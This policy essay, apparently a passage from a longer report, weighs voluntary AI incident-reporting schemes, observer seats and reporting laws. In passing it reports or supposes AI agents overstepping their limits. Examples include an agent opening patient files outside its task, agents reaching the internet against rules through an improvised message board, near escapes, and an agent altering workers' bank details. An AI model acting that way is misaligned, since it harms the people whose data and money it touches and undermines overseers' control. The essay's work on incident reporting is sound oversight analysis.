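On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small, voluntary international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Countries and other interested parties would first agree on common categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

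Wong's best argument is that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use the models also see failures and near misses. Many of these would not trigger any existing reporting duty. For example, a hospital might notice an agent trying to open patient files outside its task and stop it before it succeeded. Singapore's pilot could collect such a case even if the developer never learned of it.

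The pilot could use the OECD's reporting framework instead of creating another form, since Wong wants to build on existing work. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). As of December 2026, the pilot does not appear to have started.

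Scientists went further in an October letter, calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI. Wong preferred not to begin with "an elaborate new international architecture" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). A pilot is easier to start, but its members could only ask companies for evidence. An international body could demand evidence only if states gave it that power, and the United States and China have not even signed the leaders' September declaration.

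Some companies have made promises directly to governments. In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies commit to early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

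### Company discretion and near misses

Critics of voluntary reporting object that a company can choose its own threshold and change it later. Caio Machado of The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, argues this in CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), citing a mass shooting in British Columbia. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had banned the killer's account after its systems flagged it, but had not told the police. The company maintains that the activity did not meet its threshold at the time, but has since said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria.

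The province obtained the killer's chat logs only through a lawsuit, after OpenAI refused to share them. This is strong evidence for legal powers, because a non-voting observer would have had no way to overcome the refusal. However, Machado warns that a broad reporting duty could push companies to report innocent people, such as someone writing fiction about violence. Reports about an agent's behaviour raise this problem less often, since they need not identify a user.

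Supporters of confidential schemes point to near misses. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of reporting rules, attributes the success of NASA's aviation system to its being confidential, voluntary and non-punitive. Its claim that the system drastically reduced deaths is too strong, given how much else changed in aviation. But the narrower argument about near misses is persuasive. When an AI agent nearly escapes and nobody outside the company notices, a regulator has no victim, broken system or news story to start from, and must rely on the company or a whistleblower to report it.

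A law could still require companies to report near misses, as Kara proposes. It would be hard to enforce, but it would give employees a clear rule to cite when a manager wanted to keep one quiet. Supporters of voluntary schemes also tend to overlook a weakness: staff must recognise a near miss before they can share it. In late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the company did not yet understand what this implied. A published definition of a near miss, with examples, might have led to a report, whereas confidentiality alone would not have.

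Public incident reporting can work alongside the industry schemes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Companies would have to report the worst events and could share lesser ones in confidence, while members of the public could report incidents that affected them.

### What the law adds to an observer's seat

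A non-voting seat is a poor substitute for law when a company refuses to hand over evidence. But the laws described here do not give outsiders what a good seat could, such as an early view of patterns across several companies. It is more useful to ask whether observers gain influence when a law backs the scheme than to ask whether seats or laws work better.

Suppose a labour federation with a seat at SAFE receives a redacted report about an agent that entered a payroll company's network and changed workers' bank details. Without a reporting law, the federation can ask the developer to warn the workers, but the developer can decline. If the law requires developers to report such incidents, the federation can ask whether the developer has notified the authority, and the developer's lawyers will take the question seriously. This works only if the federation's secrecy agreement lets it contact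 the authority, so an observer should insist on that exception before signing.

The law can also give observers figures to compare with an industry scheme's own. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it reviews. If SAFE had received 12 serious reports from California companies and the state's summary listed five, an observer could ask about the other seven, though they might fall outside the state's definition. The comparison would be much easier if both used the OECD's categories.

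A weak law may weaken an observer's position. California's officials found that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, and a company could cite that decision when an observer asks for more disclosure about a similar case. A law therefore helps observers most when it includes near misses and internal tests, which only the industry schemes currently cover.

### Observers with duties of their own

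Company lawyers already have reason to keep damaging details from a regulator that sits in on meetings. They would be even more cautious if the regulator had a legal duty to investigate every violation, because it could not overlook minor ones.

The federal process may face this difficulty from the start. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the companies that would report to the task force. Another leader, Scott Kupor, has said that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That approach is sensible for an enforcer, but it does not encourage engineers to volunteer embarrassing near misses.

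There is little direct evidence of how much the prospect of enforcement deters AI companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications even though the Commission's investigation was already public, but the State Department had the forms in its systems and might have traced them. A company can more easily stay silent about an agent that its own staff stopped in time, and a confidential scheme most needs reports of those cases.

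The federal guidance offers a partial solution. Companies must still meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They share details of control incidents and near misses voluntarily with specialist centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. NIST does not punish companies, so its centre would be a better observer at SAFE than the Federal Trade Commission. The centre would need a written rule on what it passes to enforcers, much as the nuclear regulator limits its use of operators' reviews. The rule could make an exception for immediate danger to people outside the company, which members would know about before they filed reports.
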